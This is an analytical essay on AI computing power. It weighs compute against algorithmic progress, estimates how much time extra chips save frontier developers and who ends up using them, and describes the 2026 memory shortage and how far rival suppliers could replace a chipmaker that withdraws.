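Mertens and colleagues found a much larger role for compute, attributing 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to it. Their regression split each model's score into parts due to compute, release date and developer, plus a remainder. Algorithms shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in the data, while the compute behind the top-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold.

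That comparison probably overstates compute's contribution. The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023. The series therefore starts well behind the real frontier and reaches it by the end. At a growth rate of five times a year, compute would have grown about 56-fold over the two and a half years covered, not 5,000-fold. The 7.5-fold improvement is less affected and works out at about 3.5 times a year, in line with other studies.

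### Being first and catching up

Some estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability, and found that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that a major developer needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

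These figures are for matching a level of capability that another developer has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's skill for a fraction of the cost. This saving depends on someone having built the large model first. Chips at the frontier therefore improve one company's model and also reduce the number of chips that every developer behind it will need.

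Huang argues that China already has enough computing power to train a model like Claude Mythos. If he means that a Chinese developer could match Mythos some time after Anthropic, the catch-up estimates support him, but they don't show that the same developer could reach that level first with fewer chips. Mertens and colleagues think it unlikely that any company or country can stay in the lead without better access to computing power than its rivals.

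Catching up may matter more for misuse, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Consumer gaming GPUs are poor substitutes in today's large training runs, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if algorithms keep improving, a single one might one day be enough to train a dangerous model, and that governments could then no longer control the danger by controlling large stocks of chips.

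### Why a clean division fails

All these calculations assume that algorithms act as a multiplier that works equally well on small and large computers. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by re-creating part of the history of language models on a small scale.

They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017, but the measured gain was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and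 other changes they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement, compared with the 22,000-fold improvement reported in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

They then trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights: a modern Transformer, a Transformer without most of the later refinements, and an LSTM. The two Transformers improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so the refinements helped about as much with a lot of compute as with a little. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

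A little algebra shows why the gap widens. Leave out the loss that neither design can remove, and suppose that the old design follows *a*<sub>old</sub>*C*<sup>−α<sub>old</sub></sup> while the new one has a larger exponent, α<sub>new</sub>. Let *f* be the factor by which the new design cuts the compute needed to match the old design at *C*. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) = \text{constant} \times C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

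If the exponents are equal, *f* is the same at every scale. If they are 0.08 and 0.10, for example, *f* grows with the fifth root of compute. A design that cuts the compute needed for a small run by a factor of 10 would then cut it by a factor of about 160 for a run a million times larger.

Developers also corrected how they divided compute between larger models and more data, which made little difference on small training runs but more on large ones. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and data equally.

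Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to Transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352, correcting how compute is divided between model size and training data by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and 88% of it, measured on a log scale, depends on the amount of compute used. With 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the same inventions might improve efficiency by a factor of only 20.

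Compute grew 1.3 million-fold between those two budgets. A developer with the old algorithms would have gained only that increase, while one with the new algorithms and the old budget would have gained a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 168 requires both the larger budget and the new algorithms. On a log scale, compute alone accounts for about 63% of the total gain, algorithms alone for 14%, and the combination for 23%. Removing either the chips or the new algorithms would eliminate that 23%, so it counts in full toward the effect of each. Shares of credit that add up to 100% are therefore a poor guide to what would change if either were absent.

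Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of Transformers that are identical except that each uses more compute than the last. The algorithm appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a basic Transformer. The second result is a better description because the algorithm stays the same throughout the series.

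These results face serious objections. The largest model in the experiments was tiny by current standards, and the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating a line across about six orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and found that scale-dependent improvements still made up most of the gain, but the exact multiplier could be very different. Their LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because engineers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap between the two architectures. Gundlach and colleagues mention a training method that researchers had long thought inferior for Transformers, which turned out to be nearly as good once someone found the right settings.

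The experiments also leave out data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes much of what researchers call better algorithms to better training data, and notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI developers. Gundlach and colleagues judged that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the makers of one newer dataset claimed a factor of ten. The Gundlach study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the methods behind much of the progress since.

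The total of 3,360 also falls short of the 22,000 it was supposed to explain. This may not be a weakness, since another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that the 22,000 figure is about ten times too high because efficiency and compute rose together in the historical data. Correcting for this would eliminate the gap.

If even a modest share of algorithmic improvements work only at scale, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A shortage would also make good ideas harder to recognise, because a method that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be the best one in a large run, which only a developer with enough chips can carry out.

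### Better chips and more chips

A developer can increase training compute by using faster chips, using more of them, or training for longer. Epoch AI found that in the largest training runs since 2018, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. On a log scale, chip speed accounts for about 27% of the growth in compute, the number of chips for 40% and training time for a third. But Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because a developer who starts later can use better equipment. It estimates that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027. After that, more of the growth would have to come from faster chips or more of them.

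Speed per chip exaggerates what better technology does for a buyer, since faster chips also cost more. Performance per dollar corrects for this. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the historical improvement is about 30% a year. If training compute grows fivefold, better value for money explains

$$\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 5} = \frac{0.262}{1.609} \approx 16\%$$

of the growth on a log scale. The other 84% is a factor of about 3.8 a year, which developers get by spending more on hardware and using it for longer. More recent data are kinder to chip designers. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and 2025 the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. That raises the share to about 25%. Most of the improvement came late, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100 in new orders.

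Both figures use price to measure technical progress, but performance per dollar rises more slowly than the technology improves if Nvidia keeps part of the benefit of a better design as profit. Both also use the speeds on specification sheets and ignore memory and the links between chips, which have improved a great deal for AI agents. But they credit design with advances in manufacturing. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains to larger numbers of transistors and other manufacturing progress as well as to designs specialised for AI. The share of design alone must be lower than 16 or 25%, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

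If performance per dollar had stopped improving for five years while developers kept raising their budgets and training times as before, they would have ended up with 3.7 times less compute (1.3<sup>5</sup>). They would have needed about one more year to make that up through larger budgets and longer training alone. If performance per dollar had otherwise improved by 49% a year instead of 30%, the delay would be about 20 months. Five years of technical progress across the whole industry therefore has a substantial effect, but one engineer's part in it is very small.

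However, developers might not have raised their budgets so much if chips had never got better. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the Jevons paradox, in which the cost of computing falls but usage rises faster, so total spending goes up. In that case, some of the growth in spending is itself a result of better chips, and the 16% underestimates their effect. Limits on electricity also make better chips more important. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power roughly quadrupled each year because newer chips do more with the same electricity. When a developer can't get more power, it can't make up for inefficient chips by buying more of them.

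Growth in compute has so far depended more on chip production and developers' spending than on the quality of each chip. On that evidence, a company that expands production adds more to AI capability than one that spends the same amount on a modest design improvement, as long as there are buyers for the extra chips.

### How many days one per cent is worth

The growth rate also makes it possible to translate extra compute into time. If a developer's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and a certain level of ability requires an amount *C*\*, the developer reaches that level after

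$$t^* = \frac{\ln(C^*/C_0)}{\ln g}$$

years, where *C*<sub>0</sub> is what it has today. With 1% more compute throughout, *C*<sub>0</sub> becomes 1.01 *C*<sub>0</sub>, and the date moves forward by ln(1.01)/ln *g*. For a developer whose compute grows fourfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did from 2023 to 2025, this is

$$\frac{\ln 1.01}{\ln 4} = \frac{0.00995}{1.386} \approx 0.0072 \text{ years} \approx 2.6 \text{ days.}$$

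One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100e, worth about $440 million at that year's H100 price. A single H100 would have brought forward whatever OpenAI was about to achieve by roughly 13 seconds. A chip's effect also depends on when it is available. If OpenAI received a single delivery of 17,000 H100e and its fleet then quadrupled over the next year, those chips would make up a quarter of 1% of the total and bring progress forward by less than a day.

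The result depends on the growth rate, as the table shows.

| Yearly growth | 1% more compute | 10% more | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (constant spending, better chips) | 14 days | 4.4 months | 2.6 years |
| 2.5 times | 4 days | 5 weeks | 9 months |
| 4 times | 2.6 days | 3.6 weeks | 6 months |
| 12 times (compute 4, algorithms 3) | 1.5 days | 2 weeks | 3.3 months |

The last row is for a developer whose algorithms triple in efficiency every year regardless of how many chips it has. It would soon reach the same level through better methods, so the extra 1% saves only 1.5 days. If algorithmic progress is instead proportional to compute, because it comes from experiments or from methods that work only at scale, the saving is again 2.6 days. The true figure is probably between the two.

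Even 1.5 days is an overestimate when something other than chips limits the developer. Extra chips do little for a company with too few researchers to think of experiments worth running. High-quality text may also run short. Bengio and colleagues put the public internet's supply at about 10 trillion tokens, and some developers already train on nearly that much, although synthetic data can help where a program can check the answers. Chips can't run without electricity, and several weeks or months normally pass between delivery and use. A developer short of money can't buy the additional chips unless the larger supply lowers the price.

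Compute itself seems to have been the tightest limit on leading developers in 2026. Axios reported in April that even record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, and Epoch AI found that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% in the first months of the year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

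The estimate of 2.6 days could also be too low. If compute grows more slowly, each additional per cent is worth more time, up to two weeks if developers stop raising their budgets and rely on better chips alone. Epoch AI thinks a slowdown is likely within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up the economy, because fourfold annual growth would eventually require the world to more than double its investment in AI every year. Extra compute can also bring in money for more chips by letting a developer release a better model sooner or serve more customers. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up even on a fixed stock of chips, which the research organisation Forethought considers plausible. In that case, a head start of a few days could grow into a much larger lead.

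## Who ends up using an additional chip

The estimate that one more H100 would speed OpenAI up by 13 seconds assumes that OpenAI gets the chip. Most AI chips go to somebody else, and a chip usually passes through several companies before anyone runs a model on it.

### From the factory to the user

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and joins it to its memory about eight weeks before. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers then go to a data centre for installation, which CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 took about three months. It had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025, after cloud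 companies had received them.

Most chips end up with a few very large owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. The other owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, businesses that want to keep their data in-house, and national laboratories.

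All of the big five except Meta rent computing power to outsiders. Rental contracts typically last five years, and one that Meta signed with CoreWeave in 2025, for $14.2 billion, runs to the end of 2031. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, so a GPU owned by one of those companies may serve a business that has only dealt with Microsoft.

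A chip's use also changes as it ages. For Nvidia's designs since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Many chips stay in service after that, for smaller models or for customers who don't need the fastest hardware, so a supplier would have to check more than once to know how its chips are used.

### Colossus 1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. The first 100,000 GPUs were running by September 2024. By the end of 2025 there were about 230,000, of two generations, with a combined capacity of 276,000 H100e. SpaceX then acquired xAI, and in May 2026 it rented out the entire data centre to Anthropic, one of xAI's direct competitors. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's stock-market filing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May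 2029 for capacity in Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2, and either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX because it badly needed chips. Amodei told a developer conference that the company's revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when it had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. The mixture of GPU types made the site poorly suited to training Grok, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* explains, but it matters less for inference. Anthropic said it would use the new capacity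 mainly to raise its paying customers' usage limits.

Nvidia sold these GPUs to a company that wanted to train Grok, and less than two years later they were running Claude to answer questions. Anyone at Nvidia who had predicted the chips' use from the customer would have been wrong about the developer, the model and the kind of work, but right that a frontier developer would use them. The change of developer matters a great deal to someone who trusts one developer's precautions more than another's, but little to someone who worries about frontier AI in general.

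Anthropic uses the GPUs at Colossus 1 in Memphis for inference, but they may still contribute to training, depending on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have kept the strict limits on its customers, the extra GPUs only increase the use of existing models. If it would have taken chips from its researchers to serve those customers, the extra GPUs free other chips for research and training. Anthropic was probably doing some of each.

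*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting computing power to those two companies. Google has been due to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs since October 2026, and the start-up Reflection AI has a contract worth $150 million a month. Google is renting these GPUs even though it owns more AI chips than anyone else and rents some of its own to Anthropic.

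### How much the leading developers use

Because chip owners and users differ, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much computing power five frontier developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates below are in millions of H100e.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
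| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about Colossus 1 and 2 |

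The central estimates add up to 6.1 million. The low ends add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, but the true total is unlikely to be near either, because all five estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

OpenAI's figure is more reliable than most. The company disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power each type of chip draws and the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. Anthropic's figure is less reliable. It starts from 1.4 gigawatts, which is what OpenAI told its investors about Anthropic, a competitor. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.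 This may be because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year. It also pays less for many of them because they are Amazon's and Google's own designs.

For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from the 5 million H100e that Google owned and judged that about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief had disclosed that about half of its AI computing power served the cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mostly through business customers of Google's Gemini, and 57% of the other half:

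$$3.42 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.57 \text{ million}$$

The two percentages involve a lot of guesswork. DeepMind's overall share could be anything from a third to two-thirds, and the share for Meta's lab is just as uncertain. All five figures cover chips available to a developer, some of which may be idle at any moment.

Chip designers had sold around 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to service, about 16 million were operating, and the five developers' 6.1 million made up 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were operating and the share would appear to be 51%, but the correct figure would be somewhat lower because fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running too. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half.

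Nobody has a full breakdown of the other 10 million or so. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements, videos and posts, now often with large transformers. Less prominent developers train language models, and many companies run models whose weights anyone can download. Other chips are used to generate images and sound, or for research in biology and robotics. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI leaves out most of the computing power that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, so some of the 10 million run those models too. Including it could raise that figure by up to a quarter.

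The rest is therefore also used mostly for AI. The 38% is a reasonable measure of who could build the most dangerous new models, but it leaves out many of the chips that matter for misuse of existing models, including those that run downloaded ones.

### The average chip and the next one

A supplier deciding whether to make more chips needs to know where the extra ones will go. Each developer's share of existing chips can be a poor guide, because the leading developers have been growing faster than everyone else and so take a larger share of new chips than they hold of existing ones.

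Suppose that the five developers quadruple their computing power in a year while the world's operating stock triples. They go from 6.1 million to 24.5 million H100e, and the world from 16 million to 48 million. The developers have then taken 18.4 million of the 32 million added, or 57%. In general, if *s* is their share at the start and *g* is the factor by which each stock grows,

$$\text{share of additions} = s \times \frac{g_{\text{developers}} - 1}{g_{\text{world}} - 1} = 0.38 \times \frac{4 - 1}{3 - 1} \approx 0.57$$

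These growth rates are close to those of 2025. Epoch AI's rougher estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100e for the same five developers, so their computing capacity grew slightly more than fourfold over the year. If the world's operating stock tripled to 16 million H100e, the developers took about 44% of the increase. That share is less than 57% because they started the year with only 27% of the total.

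The answer is sensitive to how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. If it grows only 2.6-fold a year, the latest figure from Epoch AI, and the developers' stock still quadruples, their share of additions rises to 72%. But the developers can't outgrow the world at that pace for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's computing power and kept quadrupling it each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their stock could grow only slightly faster than the world's total.

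Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing power it had shipped the quarter before, and a tenth of the computing power that all chip designers combined had sold by the end of 2025.

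### Who would have gone without

Even the 57% figure only describes where new chips go, while a supplier's effect depends on what would change if there were one chip fewer. Suppose Nvidia doesn't make a chip that OpenAI would have used. OpenAI's cloud provider will probably find another, perhaps by outbidding a smaller cloud company. If that company then raises its prices slightly and a university postpones an experiment, the missing chip has reduced the university's computing rather than OpenAI's.

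Economists would describe this with elasticities. The elasticity of a group's demand is the percentage by which it cuts its use when the price rises by 1%. If supply is fixed and the price adjusts until all the chips are in use, the share of one extra chip that ends up increasing the developers' use is

$$\frac{s\,e_{\text{developers}}}{s\,e_{\text{developers}} + (1 - s)\,e_{\text{others}}}$$

If the developers' share *s* is 38%, their elasticity is 0.5 and everyone else's is 1.5, an extra chip raises the developers' computing power by only 0.17 of a chip, and the rest goes to others. If the elasticities are swapped, the developers get 0.65 of a chip. These elasticities are invented, and good measurements don't seem to exist, but the range shows how much the result depends on who cuts back when chips are scarce.

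Recent prices suggest that the leading developers don't give way easily. In August 2025 an H100e cost between $1.30 and $1.60 an hour on long contracts. If the GPUs that Google is renting from SpaceX are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying

$$\frac{\$920\text{ million}}{280{,}000 \times 730\text{ hours}} \approx \$4.50$$

for each H100e-hour, about three times as much. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are the likeliest cause of the 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026. Customers who can't keep up with such prices are the ones who go without, and most of them are not frontier developers.

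On the other side, at least one frontier developer was short of chips early in 2026, when Anthropic was restricting its paying customers because it didn't have enough. Price may also not decide who gets the next chip. Nvidia can't get enough chips from TSMC to fill its orders, so the next one may go to whoever is next in line, even if someone else would have paid more. In that case, the buyer could be identified from Nvidia's order book, which outsiders can't see.

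Chips made for one country can displace chips for another in the same way. Nvidia had about 250,000 H200s made for China. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, argues that making them probably took manufacturing capacity away from American customers, who were waiting for newer chips that need the same production lines. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a company that wants a US licence to sell H200s to China has to show that the sale will not take capacity away from American customers.

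### The memory shortage of 2026

Competition for capacity also affects products unrelated to AI. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of phones, laptops and games consoles. High-bandwidth memory, the kind in AI chips, is made of stacked DRAM chips. Both start from the same wafers, as Scientific American's *The AI boom is coming for the Switch 2* explains, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron must choose how much of each to make. High-bandwidth memory brings in more money, and they have favoured it. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM for their CPUs, so data centres compete with phone makers for the same DRAM as well as for the wafers.

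Nintendo's Switch 2 console contains 12 gigabytes of DRAM, and the company's shares fell by nearly 11% when its president warned that high memory prices could start to cut into profits. Apple and Qualcomm have raised prices because of chip shortages. Nvidia is affected too, despite its size. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, August 2026) reported that many servers with Nvidia's AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of the cost of memory.

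Nvidia has to divide its memory supply between gaming cards and AI chips. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia was cutting production of its current RTX 50 cards and would release no new gaming chip in 2026, the first year without one in nearly three decades. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company was still shipping all its gaming products and working with suppliers to get more memory.

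Nvidia would have a financial reason to do this. A B200 has six times as much memory as an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, but a data-centre GPU sells for more than ten times the price of a high-end gaming card. The division that sells AI chips keeps about 65 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, compared with 40 cents in the graphics division. On these rough figures, Nvidia earns at least 2.7 times as much operating profit per gigabyte of memory from an AI chip as from a gaming card.

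In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but Epoch AI estimates that they used only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into products such as phones and computers. An extra wafer would have done little for AI that year, because memory and packaging were limiting production. A supplier's contribution therefore depends on which part of the supply chain is short at the time, and the makers of a less prominent component can matter more than the makers of the processor.

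### Ordinary memory and gaming cards

During a shortage, a company that makes DRAM for phones can slow AI development or speed it up, depending on where the wafers come from. If Samsung uses an existing production line for phone memory when it could have made AI memory there, it slows AI a little. If a smaller manufacturer that can't make AI memory opens a new factory for phone memory, the price of phone memory falls, and Samsung has more reason to switch its own lines to AI memory. Suppose the new factory adds ten wafers of phone memory a day and Samsung responds by moving four from phones to AI. Phone makers gain six wafers and AI developers gain four, even though the smaller manufacturer has never sold anything to an AI company.

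Gaming cards can have either effect too. A card sold to a gamer uses memory that might have gone into AI chips. A million RTX 5090s contain 32 million gigabytes of memory, enough for about 167,000 B200s. Those B200s would have the computing power of roughly 420,000 H100s, or 2% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. This is an upper limit, because the B200s would also need scarce packaging, and phone and laptop makers would buy some of the memory if Nvidia stopped making the cards. If frontier developers got between 0.17 and 0.65 of each extra chip, as in the invented examples, they would gain at most the equivalent of 70,000 to 270,000 H100s.

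But TrendForce notes that universities, start-ups and Chinese state-owned companies increasingly use the latest gaming cards to train and run AI models. A start-up that buys gaming cards instead of renting data-centre GPUs leaves those GPUs for someone else, possibly a frontier developer. A Chinese state-owned company that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips doesn't have that alternative, so gaming cards add directly to what it can do with AI.

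An engineer who designs gaming cards could argue in 2026 that the work slows frontier AI very slightly, because the cards use memory that could otherwise go to AI developers. The argument holds only if most of the cards reach people who play games, and only while memory is scarce. Samsung and SK Hynix are expanding production, which takes years, but once there is enough memory for everyone, making gaming cards will no longer leave less for AI developers.

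## What changes when a supplier, engineer or investor withdraws

Suppose AMD stopped selling AI chips because its directors decided the chips were dangerous. Its customers would still want chips, and most would try to buy from Nvidia or rent Google's instead. AMD's decision would reduce the world's supply only by the amount its rivals couldn't replace.

### How much of the gap rivals fill

When a supplier withdraws *q* chips a year, buyers compete for the remaining ones and the price rises. Some buyers then give up, and rival suppliers make more. Let *Q* be total output, *e*<sub>D</sub> the elasticity of buyers' demand, and *e*<sub>S</sub> the elasticity of rivals' supply, or the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%. If the price rises by a fraction *x*, buyers give up *e*<sub>D</sub>*xQ* chips and rivals add *e*<sub>S</sub>*xQ*. The price stops rising when the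 two together equal the missing *q*:

$$q = (e_D + e_S)\,x\,Q$$

Rivals have replaced their part of this, so total output has fallen by the part that buyers gave up:

$$e_D\,x\,Q = q \times \frac{e_D}{e_D + e_S}$$

In the first months after a withdrawal, when every factory is at capacity, *e*<sub>S</sub> might be 0.2. If *e*<sub>D</sub> is 1, then 83 of every 100 withdrawn chips are not replaced. Once rivals have had years to build factories, *e*<sub>S</sub> might be 4, and only 20 are not replaced. These values are illustrative, and the table shows the unreplaced share for other values.

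| Rivals' response to a 1% price rise | Buyers cut 0.5% | Buyers cut 1% | Buyers cut 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% more output | 71% | 83% | 91% |
| 1% more output | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 4% more output | 11% | 20% | 33% |

The formula assumes that the supplier who leaves is small. If that supplier made 60% of all chips, its rivals would start from 40% of the market, and *e*<sub>S</sub> would count for only 40% as much. The long-run figure would then rise from 20% to about 38%. Even that estimate is rough, because the formula is meant for small changes.

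By the same reasoning, when a buyer withdraws, output falls by *q* × *e*<sub>S</sub>/(*e*<sub>D</sub> + *e*<sub>S</sub>). This fraction and the seller's add up to one. In the long-run example, a seller who withdraws 100 chips reduces output by 20, while a buyer who gives up 100 reduces it by 80. If factories can't expand at all, the seller's withdrawal reduces output by the full 100, and the buyer's has no effect because someone else buys the chips. Someone who wants fewer chips to be made therefore has more influence as a seller during a shortage, and more as a buyer once factories have had time to adjust.

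### Which companies others could replace

Nvidia and AMD design their chips, but TSMC manufactures them for both. If TSMC's factories are full and AMD withdraws, Nvidia can use the wafers AMD would have used. The total supply of computing power then falls only by the difference between what AMD and Nvidia would produce from those wafers. If Nvidia got 10% less computing power from each wafer, the loss would be a tenth of AMD's output. If TSMC withdrew, neither company would have wafers.

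TSMC's factories seem to be full. On 4 December 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, opened a ceremony at the company's Arizona site by telling customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, followed him on stage and asked for more. Wei was joking, but he had said much the same in June, when he told reporters that demand had outstripped supply and that TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). If AMD gave up its wafers, other companies would want them immediately, but not all of those companies make AI chips. Apple expects the Arizona site to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, so some of AMD's wafers could end up in phones.

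Nvidia would be harder to replace than AMD because it is much larger. A rival with a chip already in production could ship more units about four months after TSMC started on the extra wafers, but it would also need far more memory and packaging than it had ever ordered. Nvidia's customers would have to adapt software they had written for its GPUs. Much of Nvidia's output would probably be missing in the first year. After a few years, other companies would have replaced most of it, because the factories would still exist and many of Nvidia's engineers would be working for its rivals.

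Few companies could replace TSMC. Only Samsung and Intel also make the most advanced chips, and Mint puts TSMC's share at more than 90%, so the other two would have to grow about tenfold to make up for its loss. Even TSMC can't expand quickly. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but the additional 3-nanometre factory it announced in October will not start mass production until the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

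Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, was also in short supply in 2026. In July, Wei described TSMC's capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). But customers have alternatives. TSMC passes some of the work to outside firms, and Intel sells a competing method. In October an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and then couldn't get enough packaging from it. He hinted that it would (Asianet Newsable, *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*).

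Memory makers are also close to their limits. Samsung has sold all the HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through the end of the decade. If one of the three manufacturers closed, the others could make more memory for AI by making less for phones and laptops. Kim, in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*, reports KB Securities' estimate that HBM4 needs about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory. At that ratio, each gigabyte of HBM4 they replaced would mean about three fewer gigabytes of memory for phones and laptops.

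A manufacturer that left only the AI market would make even less difference. If Samsung stopped making high-bandwidth memory and used those production lines for phone memory, the price of phone memory would fall, and SK Hynix and Micron would have a reason to switch some of their lines to high-bandwidth memory. Once they had converted those lines, about as much of each kind of memory would reach the market as before, but from different companies.

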